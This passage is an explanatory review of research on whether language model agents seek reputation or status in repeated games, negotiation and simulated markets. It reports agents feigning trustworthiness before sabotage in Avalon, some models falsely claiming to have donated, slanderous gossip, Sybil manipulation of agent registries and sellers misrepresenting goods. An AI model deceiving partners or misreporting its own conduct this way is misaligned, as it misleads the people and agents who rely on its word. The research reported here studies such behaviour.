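# Do language model agents seek reputation or status when they interact repeatedly?

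## What reputation and status are, and what would count as seeking them

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. A language model agent is such a model run in a loop with instructions, and often with memory and tools, so that it can carry out tasks over many steps, such as searching files, sending messages, buying things, and writing and running code. Developers now run many of these agents together, so the same agents meet repeatedly, sometimes with a record of what each one did before. Under those conditions, people form reputations and rankings, and they make some effort to protect or improve their own. Researchers have looked for similar behavior among agents in repeated games, in simulated societies and on social networks whose users are agents. What they can conclude depends a good deal on how they define "reputation",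 "status" and "seeking".

### Reputation, status, power and deference

Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, define a reputation as a belief about an actor's traits or tendencies that is based on the actor's past behaviour. They were writing about states, but the definition also works for language model agents. An agent's reputation is what others believe about its likely conduct, based on its record or on reports of it. "Belief" here can simply mean an expectation that shows in what the other agents predict or do. An agent can have several reputations at once, such as one for honesty among its customers and another for slowness among its colleagues, so it helps to specify what the reputation is for and who holds the belief.

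Deference means moving towards another agent's judgement or request because of who that agent is, rather than because of a good argument. Status is an agent's rank in the respect or deference that others give it. It is relative in a way that reputation is not, since all the members of a group can have a reputation for honesty but they cannot all rank first.

Power is also different from status. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, treat power as influence through control over resources or the capacity to punish, and status as respect, admiration and deference that people give voluntarily. Their example of power without status is a supervisor who got the job through nepotism and whose subordinates do not respect him.

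An agent can have any one of these without the others. Suppose four agents maintain a piece of software together.

- The tester has filed accurate bug reports for months. The others expect its next report to be accurate too, though they still rerun every test themselves and pay it no special regard. It has a reputation.
- The gatekeeper arrived this morning and holds the only permission to add code to the shared version. The others meet its formatting demands because their work gets stuck if they don't. It has power.
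- The architect is also new, but the other agents' instructions give it the title "chief architect". They greet it first and praise it, although it has yet to propose anything on which they could give way. It has status.
- The note-taker has no title and no record. One colleague's instructions happen to name it as the authority on the wording of minutes, and that colleague accepts its wording. It receives deference on one matter, from one agent, and ranks above nobody.

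In practice, a good record often earns respect, and respect often brings influence, so the three tend to occur together. Dafoe and colleagues conjecture that the link is weakest where institutions fix the ranks, as with a seat on the UN Security Council, which depends little on what its holder did last year. A title written into an agent's instructions works in much the same way.

### What a reputation attaches to

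It is harder to say what a reputation belongs to when it is an agent's rather than a person's, because an agent is made of several parts. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) formally describes an agent as repeated calls to a model with fixed parameters, which turns a prompt into an output. Each call adds the relevant memories or tool results to the prompt. The parts that matter for reputation are the model, the instructions, the memory and a persistent name.

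*Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes the parts of one such agent, Ada, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. The model by itself carries nothing over from one session to the next, so the software around it supplies all the continuity. At each call, this software inserts a fixed identity statement, and it draws on memories from earlier sessions and a document that sets out Ada's voice and eleven values. None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so Ada's operators could switch to a different model and keep the name.

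An agent can have a reputation only if other agents remember its past actions or a public ledger records them, and if a stable name links those actions to the agent. An agent that forgets everything between sessions can therefore have a reputation without knowing it, but it cannot deliberately protect that reputation unless it learns of the record or the audience from its prompt. An experiment on reputation has to state what information about past actions is available to the agent and to its observers.

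New identities can be very cheap. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents, and its contracts have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. It keeps identities in one registry and feedback about them in another (*AgentValve*, 2026). *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined the agents registered under the standard and found that most of the identities were placeholders with no working agent behind them. It also found widespread manipulation of scores through Sybils, which are many identities under one controller. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that if a new identity costs little, the loss of a reputation need not be permanent, and the threat of losing it may not discipline any agent.

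The process that earns an agent's reputation may not be the one that benefits from it. That process may end with the session, and another, perhaps running a different model, may then act under the same name. This difficulty has no good human parallel, because the person who behaves well today is the same person who is rewarded tomorrow. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five openly available models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to: the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or intentions. Before training, the models judged an identical deployment to be themselves in fewer than 1% of responses. After training, models that had learned to identify with their weights did so in 70% of responses and those that identified with their goal in 80%, while those that identified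 with the running process never did. The study did not examine reputation, but if training can change what a model counts as itself this much, it may also affect whether the model treats a copy's reputation as its own.

### When a good name pays

The donation game is a simple model of the basic incentive. In each round, an agent can give up c points to give its partner b points, where b is larger than c. If c = 1 and b = 3, each agent earns 2 points when both give and nothing when both refuse. Refusing earns an agent 1 more point in that round whatever its partner does, so an agent that cares only about its payoff and expects no further rounds will refuse.

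Now let the game go on. After each round there is a further one with probability w. Others notice a refusal with probability q, and once they notice it they never help that agent again. An agent in good standing then faces a simple comparison. Refusing saves c now. Giving protects a stream of future rounds, each worth b − c. The next round takes place with probability w, the one after with probability w², and so on, which adds up to w/(1−w) × (b−c). A refusal loses that stream with probability q. So giving pays when

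q × w/(1−w) × (b−c) ≥ c.

A longer game can make up for refusals being noticed less often, up to a point. If others notice every refusal (q = 1), w must be at least 1/3, which means a game of one and a half rounds on average. If they notice one refusal in four (q = 0.25), w must be at least 2/3, or three rounds on average. If they notice one in twenty (q = 0.05), w must be at least 10/11, or eleven rounds on average.

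Now suppose that a caught agent can buy a new name at price k, and that others treat newcomers as being in good standing. A caught agent then never loses more than k, so giving also requires q × k ≥ c. With q = 0.25, a new name would have to cost at least 4, which is more than one act of help is worth to the agent that receives it. If new names are nearly free, no value of w is enough to sustain cooperation.

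Everything so far applies whether or not a player has the same partner next round. When the partner is the same, the mechanism is direct reciprocity. Indirect reciprocity means helping those known to have helped others, so that a good record earns help from strangers. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, point out that direct reciprocity requires each player to recognise individuals and remember past dealings with them. Indirect reciprocity also requires players to follow what third parties do to one another, which names and gossip make easier.

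*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) presents the founding model, a simulated population in which random pairs met, one as possible donor and one as recipient. A donor's public "image score" rose by one if it helped and fell by one if it refused. Each player had a threshold and helped only recipients whose score reached it, and players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. In one run with 100 players, every surviving player after 166 generations followed the same rule of helping anyone whose score was zero or higher.

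From a simplified version with two scores, good and bad, they derived a condition for stable cooperation, which is that the probability of knowing a partner's score must exceed c/b. With the numbers above, that is one third, however long the game lasts. This is stricter than the condition in the worked example, where q = 0.25 was enough given a long future. The conditions differ because cooperation depends on how long a record lasts as well as how many players see it. In the simplified model, the score reflects only a player's latest act as donor, so helping once erases an earlier refusal, whereas in the worked example a noticed refusal ends all help for good.

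In the same simulations, Nowak and Sigmund let players consider their own score as well as the recipient's. When everyone could see every score, the most common rule was to help only while one's own score was below 1, since a higher score brought no further benefit. When only some onlookers saw each act, the most common rule was to keep helping up to a score of 4, because much of the help went unseen. When players considered only their own scores, cooperation fell below 0.1%, because a good score brings no benefit if nobody considers it when deciding whom to help.

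A known flaw of image scoring is that a player who refuses to help a cheat loses points for it, just as the cheat did. Panchanathan and Boyd showed in *A tale of two defectors* that once players sometimes make mistakes, image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity, while a rule based on "standing" can. Under a standing rule, refusing someone who deserves it does not damage a player's reputation. Nowak and Sigmund's 2005 review reports a calculation by Ohtsuki and Iwasa that covered all 4,096 strategies of a certain simple type. Only eight were stable, and all eight distinguish justified from unjustified refusals. To make that distinction, a player has to know about the partner's earlier partners too. Human players seem not to count on others having this information. In the experiments, people who had justifiably refused a cheat gave more in the following round, as if to make up for it.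 A language model agent with a full log in its prompt has the information, though it may not use it.

The theory also takes for granted which acts count as good. Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) stress this gap in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, which is about how costly and cheap signals acquire prestige.

### Four claims and the evidence each needs

"Agents care about their reputation" can mean at least four things, and evidence for the weaker ones often passes for evidence of the stronger. They form a ladder:

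1. Tracking. Agents keep track of others' records.
2. Acting. Agents treat others differently because of those records.
3. Investing. Agents change their own conduct, at some cost, in order to gain or keep reputation or status.
4. Valuing. Agents do this even when standing brings them nothing else.

An agent starts seeking reputation when it invests in its own. If it only tracks other agents' reputations and acts on that information, it is a good judge of others but may not care at all what they think of it.

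Tracking reputation is the easiest to show. An experimenter changes a partner's record, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the agent's prediction about that partner changes. Repeating a score from the prompt is weak evidence of tracking, so a better test requires the agent to piece the record together from many past encounters. Acting on reputation requires that the prediction also affect how the agent treats the partner. If two partners swap records, the agent should swap how much it helps each one. An agent could pass the first test and fail the second by correctly predicting that a partner will cheat and then helping it anyway.

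Many demonstrations fail to show that an agent is investing in its reputation, because generosity alone doesn't prove it. As Nowak and Sigmund observe, a selfish player who gives to keep its score high and an altruist who gives out of concern for others behave alike. A study can tell them apart by comparing a choice that others will see with the same choice made in private. The difference between the two choices is called image concern. In the human experiments that Nowak and Sigmund review, many players became more than twice as likely to give when they knew that others would hear of it, and giving was more frequent in early rounds, when a good record had the most time to bring benefits. Some people also gave when nobody would ever know. This giving was not an investment in reputation, but a study without a private condition would have counted it as one.

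An agent seeks standing instrumentally if it does so because standing brings some other reward, and stops when it no longer does. Under the worked condition, such an agent should give more as q and w rise, and should stop giving in a round it knows to be the last.

Unequal standing in a group does not show whether its members seek status, because others confer status and an agent can acquire it without trying. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave two copies of one small OpenAI model the labels of senior expert and junior trainee and had them rate film reviews. The "junior" copy moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the "senior" copy in 24%. Neither copy did anything to obtain its place in this clear hierarchy. Luck, skill or an early start can also put one agent on top. Conversely, a group may stay flat if all its members compete for rank equally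 hard and equally well. Evidence of seeking therefore has to come from what agents give up for standing, which the final ranking does not show.

Terminal seeking, which means valuing standing for itself, is the hardest kind to establish, even in humans. Anderson and colleagues reviewed the human evidence against four criteria for a fundamental motive. It must affect long-term well-being and health, drive a wide range of behaviour, appear across cultures and personalities, and be "nonderivative", meaning not a by-product of some other motive. They conclude that the desire for status meets all four, but for the nonderivative criterion they concentrated on one rival explanation, the need to belong. People whose friends or colleagues respected them more were happier, even after controlling for how accepted they felt. This is evidence against the need to belong as the explanation, but weaker evidence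 against the possibility that people want respect for the favours and influence it brings. The well-being criterion has no agreed counterpart in a language model, but the nonderivative criterion applies directly, because an experimenter can remove everything else that standing brings and see whether the model still seeks it.

Huberman, Loch and Önçüler, in *Status as a Valued Resource*, ran a test of this kind on students. Each member of a group of four received 30 cards and sent some of them to the experimenter, who drew one card from the pool. The owner of that card entered a lottery for $20, with a chance of winning that rose with the number of cards they had kept. Sending more cards therefore raised a player's chance of entering the lottery but lowered their chance of winning it. In one version of the game, the experimenter announced who had entered the lottery and encouraged the others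 to congratulate that person. The players would part after the session, so being congratulated could not help them later. They sent 17.72 cards on average in this version, against 16.09 without the announcement.

The result is suggestive but rather small. The whole increase came from the men, who went from 16.68 cards to 19.70, while the women stayed at about 15.3. Under the game's rules, players who cared only about expected money should have sent about 13, so both groups sent more than that, and applause explains only part of the excess. The published version of *Status as a Valued Resource* found the effect in five national cultures, though its strength varied widely.

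Even giving up money for standing would not prove to Dafoe and colleagues that someone values standing for its own sake. They argue that the sacrifice is consistent with an instrumental motive, because building a reputation always means accepting a loss now for a gain later. A habit of defending one's name can also be useful precisely because it persists when the losses outweigh the gains. They consider it largely futile to argue over which of the two motives drives states and their leaders.

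Experimenters have more ways to test for this in agents. They can delete the agent's memory after the session, tell it that there will be no later round, and repeat the identical situation a thousand times with and without an audience. If the agent still gives something up for standing under those conditions, it meets the definition of terminal seeking, which concerns conduct and doesn't imply any feelings. There would still be room for doubt, because the agent may not have believed that nothing would follow, or it may be repeating a pattern from its training, where standing was rewarded or where the people in the text behaved as if it was.

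## Whether a public record makes agents cooperate in repeated games

Repeated games are a good way to test whether agents invest in a reputation, because the experimenter controls how much a good record is worth. A reputation forms in much the same way in all of these games. One agent acts, another observes the act, and somebody judges it. The first agent's next partner then reads a record of the act or the judgement before choosing how to treat that agent.

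Suppose agent A refuses to help B and then meets C. In some experiments, C reads a log of A's refusal and forms its own judgment. In others, C reads B's opinion of A in a public message. C may also keep a short description of A and a score, and revise them when it hears gossip, meaning talk about an absent agent.

A record like this can raise cooperation in two ways. C can use it to choose whom to help, or A can help B because it expects C to read about it. Only A is trying to build a reputation, and a high rate of cooperation could come from either.

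### How language models judge a refusal

C's judgement of A may depend on what B did earlier. Image scoring ignores this, but other rules consider it. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models' judgements with four such rules. The rules agree that it is good to help a recipient with a good reputation and bad to refuse, but they disagree about recipients with a bad reputation.

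| Rule | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation in a simulated population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | 0.51 |
| Simple standing | good | good | 0.75 |
| Stern judging | bad | good | 0.96 |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 0.24 |

The researchers wrote 43,200 prompts, each describing a donor who helped or refused to help a recipient. Each prompt also told the model what it supposedly already thought of the recipient and asked it to call the donor good or bad. Every model except Llama 2 7B, which is small and old, generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients, but their judgments of refusing bad recipients varied. Most of the models therefore fell between image scoring and simple standing, and within most families the newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing.

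The exceptions were Llama 3.3 70B, the only model close to stern judging; Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, which mixed image scoring with shunning; and Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no consistent rule for recipients with bad reputations. Nearly all the models' verdicts also changed somewhat with the gender and apparent cultural background of the names in the story, and more with the story's setting.

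The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which 100 players copied whichever strategies earned the most. Helping gave the recipient five times what the donor gave up, and all players shared the same opinion of any given player. When each player formed a private opinion instead, Llama 3.3 70B's rule went from producing the most cooperation to almost none, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, still produced a moderate amount. This is probably because disagreements spread under stern judging. If two observers disagree about a recipient, they will also disagree about anyone who refuses to help it. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so the disagreement doesn't spread.

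Pires and colleagues also told some of the models that their goal was to maximise cooperation. All of these models moved towards image scoring, which works well when opinions are private but is far from the best rule when the record is public.

These models were judges with nothing at stake. Their answers show that they can use a record, including, in many cases, the part about the recipient, but not that a model will use it when its own points depend on the choice, or that it will do anything to improve its own record.

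### The donor game over ten generations

In an early experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2025), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave 12 language model agents 10 units of a resource each. In each of 12 rounds, a donor chose how much to give up, and the recipient received twice that amount. Before choosing, the donor saw how much the recipient had given the last time it was a donor, how much its partner in that round had given before then, and so on for up to three steps.

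After the 12 rounds, the richest six agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game started again. Over ten generations, donations tended to rise in societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fall in societies of GPT-4o agents, with no clear trend for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the best run for each model, the share that agents gave away rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. Claude agents also gave more in the first generation, before there were any survivors to learn from.

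The Claude agents seem to have rewarded generosity, since selection favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But a society can become more generous this way without any agent giving in order to improve its record. If givers end up richer, their strategies pass to the next generation, much as successful strategies did in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations.

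Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that cooperation is not an equilibrium because the game has a fixed number of rounds. An agent that cares only about its payoff has no reason to give anything in the last round. Since nobody will give anything then, whatever happened earlier, there is no reason to give in the round before that either, and so on back to the start. By this reasoning, a purely self-interested player would not keep to the strategy the Claude agents learned.

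### Agents with a reputation system built in

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a much more elaborate system, RepuNet, in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). After each meeting, RepuNet prompts an agent to describe its partner's reputation in words and score it from −1 to 1, and to do the same for itself based on how it thinks others see it. The agent then decides whether to gossip about the partner and whether to keep or cut the link between them.

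The researchers ran 20 agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, instructing some to put the group first and others to favour their own gain. One of the three scenarios was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or refuse ("defect"). Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other earned nothing. The other scenarios were a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game in which a trustee could break its agreement with an investor. The researchers then removed parts of the system and measured cooperation over the last five rounds.

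| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The written reputations accounted for most of the effect, and gossip added little. One possible reason is that the gossip contained few warnings. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of it was positive, and the agents that others talked about most had better reputations.

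It is hard to tell from this whether agents invested in their own reputations. The version "without reputations" removes both an agent's file on others and its file on itself, so the drop could come entirely from agents no longer knowing whom to trust. Ren and colleagues report that agents with better reputations cooperated more, but that is bound to happen when reputation is a judgement of past cooperation. Agents could also cut ties, and cooperative agents formed clusters that left defectors isolated. This protects cooperators from exploitation even if no agent behaves better for the sake of its reputation.

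The design also encourages agents to care about their reputations. The researchers added the self-assessment to help agents "uphold good reputations", and the software prompted agents to complete it after every encounter. If an agent did cooperate to protect its reputation, it was being regularly prompted to think about it.

### Bare records among strangers

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, did without such modules and used newer models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model. They instructed each one to maximise its own points in four games:

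- In the prisoner's dilemma, players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector earns 3 and its partner nothing.
- In the public goods game, three players each choose whether to put 1 point into a pot. The pot grows by half and all three share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own point.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that number. Otherwise the lower number counts for both, with 2 points added for the player who named it and 2 taken from the other.
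- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides whether to share the returns.

The researchers compared single games, repeated games against the same partner, and repeated games against random new partners. With new partners, each agent saw what its partner had done in the last three rounds. A fuller record also showed what the partner's own partners had done before meeting it. The runs lasted 15 rounds, but the researchers told agents that each round had an 80% chance of leading to another and weighted the points accordingly.

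The table gives the average points in each condition, scaled so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Game | Single game | Same partner | New partners, simple record | New partners, richer record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
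| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Without repetition, these models almost always defected, except GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. A public record increased cooperation, but much less than meeting the same partner again did. People may differ, since Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment in which humans gave more under indirect than direct reciprocity.

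Even the average of 0.32 probably overstates how much agents protected their reputations, because the trust game contributes so much to it. In that game, the two players earn a combined 20 points if the first player invests and 8 if it doesn't, whatever the second player does. The game's score of 0.67 therefore means that first players invested about two thirds of the time. It doesn't measure how often second players shared the returns, which would be the clearest sign of an agent protecting its reputation.

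The traveler's dilemma results are stronger evidence against the idea that agents were investing in their reputations. If both players name 5, one of them can gain a point by naming 4. Suppose others then punish the cheat by naming 2 for the three rounds in which the move stays on record. The cheat loses 3 points in each of those rounds, and with an 80% chance of each further round, its expected loss is 3 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512), or about 5.9 points. The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives a loss of about 2 points for a gain of 1. An agent that followed these incentives should have been most careful of its record in the traveler's dilemma, but the record made no visible difference there.

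A good record only helps an agent if others reward it, and these agents hardly did. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. This may mean that they treated a record of cooperation less favorably than no record. But all the agents started together, so partners without a history appeared only in the first round, and the gap may also partly reflect a general decline in cooperation as the game went on.

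Agents that invest in a reputation should also cooperate more when the future is longer, as in the worked condition for the donation game. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simple record, average points instead fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% to 90%. The weighting may also explain part of this drop, because a higher chance of continuing gives later rounds more weight, which would lower the score if cooperation faded over time. Still, there is no sign here that agents respond to a longer future as they would if they were concerned about reputation.

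The richer record lowered average scores in all four games, contrary to what the theory predicts. It showed whom each agent had refused, so partners could tell justified refusals from unjustified ones, which they cannot do with image scoring. The record nested each partner's earlier rounds inside an agent's own history, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories badly. Shortening the record from three rounds to two raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which fits that explanation. Tewolde and colleagues also point out that a few defectors can spoil everyone's interactions when partners keep changing, because all the other agents must then judge every quarrel between two agents correctly.

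In both kinds of repeated play, agents often considered strategic influence and trust in the reasoning they wrote before choosing, according to GPT-5.2, which the researchers used to classify that reasoning. With new partners, agents never mentioned reciprocity, but they mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of decisions. Agents mostly didn't act on their potential influence, even though they wrote about it and the prompt had already pointed out that future partners would see their action and might take it into account.

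### Public gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu and colleagues got very different results with a system called ALIGN, in which agents judge each other in public. Nine agents played a donation game in which the donor could give up 1 point so that the recipient gained 5. No pair met twice, so nobody could return a favour directly. After each donation or refusal, the recipient wrote a message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Every agent could read these messages for the rest of the game.

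The game ran for 36 rounds, one for each possible pair, so each agent had only four chances to give or refuse. The researchers told some groups that the game had exactly 36 rounds and others that it would continue indefinitely, although it always stopped after 36. They tested eight models, each in groups made up of copies of itself. Four were "reasoning" models, which the researchers expected to be better at strategy than ordinary chat models. The table shows how often donors gave.

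| Model | Indefinite game, no gossip | Indefinite game, gossip | 36-round game, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |

Gossip had a large effect in the indefinite game, but this comparison alone can't show that donors were protecting their reputations. Without gossip, no one else hears what a donor did, and the donor also knows nothing about the recipient. It might refuse to give only because it can't tell which partners are deserving.

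The comparison between the two gossip columns is better evidence. In both, others will read about the donor's act, and the donor can read about the recipient. They differ in whether the game has an indefinite future in which a good record could bring a return. Six of the eight models gave at least 60% of the time with an indefinite future and at most 2% of the time without one. We would expect this pattern if these models sought a good reputation for its return, since they rarely gave when theory predicted no return. Cooperation also generally rose when the researchers told agents to put more weight on future points, especially among the reasoning models.

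The donors' written reflections match what they did, though such reflections may not faithfully describe how a model reached its choice. One agent running on DeepSeek's reasoning model noted that refusing would save it 1 point now but give it a bad reputation, and that it would then lose 5 points each time it was a recipient. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite overlooked the gossip and refused, reasoning that nothing in the game could reward or punish it later.

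A general readiness to cooperate, which varies with the wording of the game, seems a more likely explanation for GPT-4o mini's choices than concern for its reputation. It gave almost as often in the 36-round game as in the indefinite one, and far less often without gossip. Those results alone would suggest that it values a good reputation even when it gains nothing from one, but it also cooperated 91% of the time without gossip in a second game, a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each round. RepuNet's agents use the same model, which is another reason not to read their high cooperation rates as a calculated investment in reputation.

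The effect of gossip looks less uniform in the second game. DeepSeek's reasoning model still cooperated every time with gossip in an indefinite game, but Llama 4 Maverick cooperated only 17% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 23%.

Zhu and colleagues didn't tell agents to cooperate or to build a reputation, but they did tell every agent that it was rational and far-sighted and cared only about its own expected payoff. Under the heading "Accountability Notice", donors read that the recipient would publish a permanent message about them. Elsewhere in the prompt, they read that future agents might act on such messages, and they had to ask themselves whether a different choice would bring a higher total payoff. The models themselves drew the conclusion from these facts that giving was worthwhile. Because the agents were told to care only about payoff, the zeros in the 36-round game are weak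 evidence about what the models would value without that instruction.

The gossip was unreliable. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused, and one running on Qwen3-235B condemned a donor who had given. Agents mostly kept cooperating despite such errors. They also gave less and less to a "greedy" agent that the researchers had programmed to always refuse. When two attackers falsely praised each other and slandered everyone else, the other agents still earned more than the attackers with most models.

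The tone and detail of the messages seem to affect cooperation. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they also told agents which number meant "good", and even then several models cooperated less than with full messages. When donors refused, the reasoning models mostly responded with criticism, while the chat models tended to be neutral. In RepuNet, by contrast, agents gave almost nothing but praise.

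It isn't clear which difference between ALIGN and CoopEval explains their opposite results. In ALIGN, the recipient of a donation gets five times what the donor gives up, compared with twice in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, and agents value future payoffs almost as much as present ones. ALIGN's agents also play against copies of their own model, which are likely to reason as they do, while CoopEval's agents faced a mixed population that included models prone to defect. Finally, agents in ALIGN are given a judgment of past behavior, while those in CoopEval have to interpret a log themselves. The models may well be able to make sacrifices for a reputation but do so only when the stakes are high and they can expect others to reward it.

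Zhu and colleagues also let donors publish reports on their own conduct, which could be false. The stronger reasoning models kept giving and mostly reported honestly. Some weaker models refused to give and then claimed they had, which lowered their own payoffs in the long run. These agents were also trying to gain a good reputation, but without giving anything up, so a study that measured only how much agents gave would miss them.

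## Reputation in negotiation, markets and games of hidden roles

In donation games and social dilemmas, the most reliable way for an agent to get a good reputation was to behave well. In other settings, an agent can gain more by earning trust and then betraying it. Researchers have looked for this behavior in a board game about traitors and in simulated markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. Negotiators may also have a reason to care what their partners think of them if they expect to meet again.

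### Reputations over 50 games of Avalon

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played 188 games of The Resistance: Avalon. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are evil. The evil players know each other, and one good player, Merlin, knows who they are. For each mission, a leader proposes a team of two or three players, and everyone discusses the proposal and then votes on it. The members of an approved team secretly choose "success" or "fail", and a single "fail" makes the mission fail. Evil wins if three of the five missions fail. Good wins if three succeed, unless an evil player then correctly guesses who Merlin is.

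In 128 of the games, agents also had a memory across games. After each game, the software revealed everyone's role, and each agent wrote a short assessment of its own play and a note on every other player. It began the next game with its last three self-assessments and all its notes on the others. Agents kept their names while their roles changed at random, and in the longest series the same five agents, Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve, played 50 games in a row.

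Ellawela found that the notes described each player in recurring terms. The most common word for Alice was "straightforward" (29 times) and for Charlie it was "subtle" (38 times). But these reputations were not very distinct. Diana was called "subtle" almost as often as Charlie, and the second most common word for both was "straightforward". A player's role mattered more. Agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. They already knew the roles when they wrote this, so they may have chosen the word to fit the role rather than to describe anything they noticed during play.

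The agents used their notes. Ellawela searched the agents' discussions for phrases such as "last game" and "tends to" and found 105 references to earlier games. In game 23, for example, Eve wanted Alice and Bob on the first mission because that pair "historically plays a bit more conservatively".

Players with better reputations were also invited onto more teams. After 20 games, Alice and Diana had received the most words of praise, and Bob and Eve the fewest. Over the next 30 games, Alice and Diana together had 150 places on approved teams, while Bob and Eve had 103. The gap was still 38% when Ellawela excluded the places that leaders gave themselves.

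This is a correlation from one group of five names, and luck may explain part of it. Agents seldom called an evil player straightforward, so anyone who drew more good roles early on would have received more praise by game 20. The average player would be good in 12 of those 20 games, but one player could easily be good in 14 and another in 10 by chance. All five agents also ran on the same model, so they had no differences in character at the start. A slight preference for one name could have reinforced itself, because players who joined successful missions may have earned more praise. A stricter test would swap the notes on Alice and Eve before game 21 and check whether the invitations changed to match.

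Alice's good reputation was a poor guide to Alice's next role, since Alice was as likely as anyone else to be evil in the next game. Some agents noticed this problem. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". Memory could still help the good players if they learned how each opponent talks when evil. Ellawela ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, using the same group sizes. Evil won 40 games with memory and 48 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

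### Trust built in order to be spent

This evidence suggests that agents track reputations and perhaps act on them. Good players could not deliberately build a reputation through the missions because the software automatically played "success" for them, though evil players could choose what to play.

An evil player who sabotages the first mission becomes one of two suspects, because that team has only two members. An evil player who plays "success" instead helps the other side towards the three missions it needs, but leaves no evidence and has a better chance of joining a later team, where a single "fail" does just as much damage. Human players call this strategy of building a good record early and sacrificing it later the "sleeper agent".

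In 18 further games, Ellawela varied how much GPT-5.1 reasoned before each decision, from an average of 7.5 seconds at low effort to 107 seconds at high effort. Evil players let early missions succeed in none of the 6 games at low effort, 5 of 6 at medium effort and 4 of 6 at high effort. The zero is probably a fluke, because Ellawela reports the same strategy in 27 of 76 other low-effort games. (The 76 may include these six, since the study's tables list only 70 others.) It is more reliable to compare the 9 of 12 games at medium and high effort with the roughly one third at low effort. That comparison still suggests that more reasoning made agents more patient, but it rests on few games.

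This is a very clear case of instrumental seeking, since the agents held back from sabotage to look trustworthy and stopped once they could profit from the trust. However, Ellawela had given them the goal by reminding evil players, in the instructions for discussions, to deceive the others "while appearing trustworthy". The agents only had to work out that early missions were a good way to do it. The trust also lasted for one game at most, because everyone then learned who had been evil. Ellawela did not measure whether an agent ever held back from sabotage to look better in the next game.

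### Sellers who plan to cheat before they leave

An online seller can follow the same strategy by treating customers honestly until it has good ratings and then selling fakes. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of human sellers on eBay whose negative feedback rose by 44% before they left the site. The paper's own simulated market used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers.

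A seller made $4 on a high-quality item, $1 on a low-quality item and $6 on a low-quality item that it advertised as high quality. Buyers found out the true quality only after paying. They then gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and each seller's totals became public after a delay.

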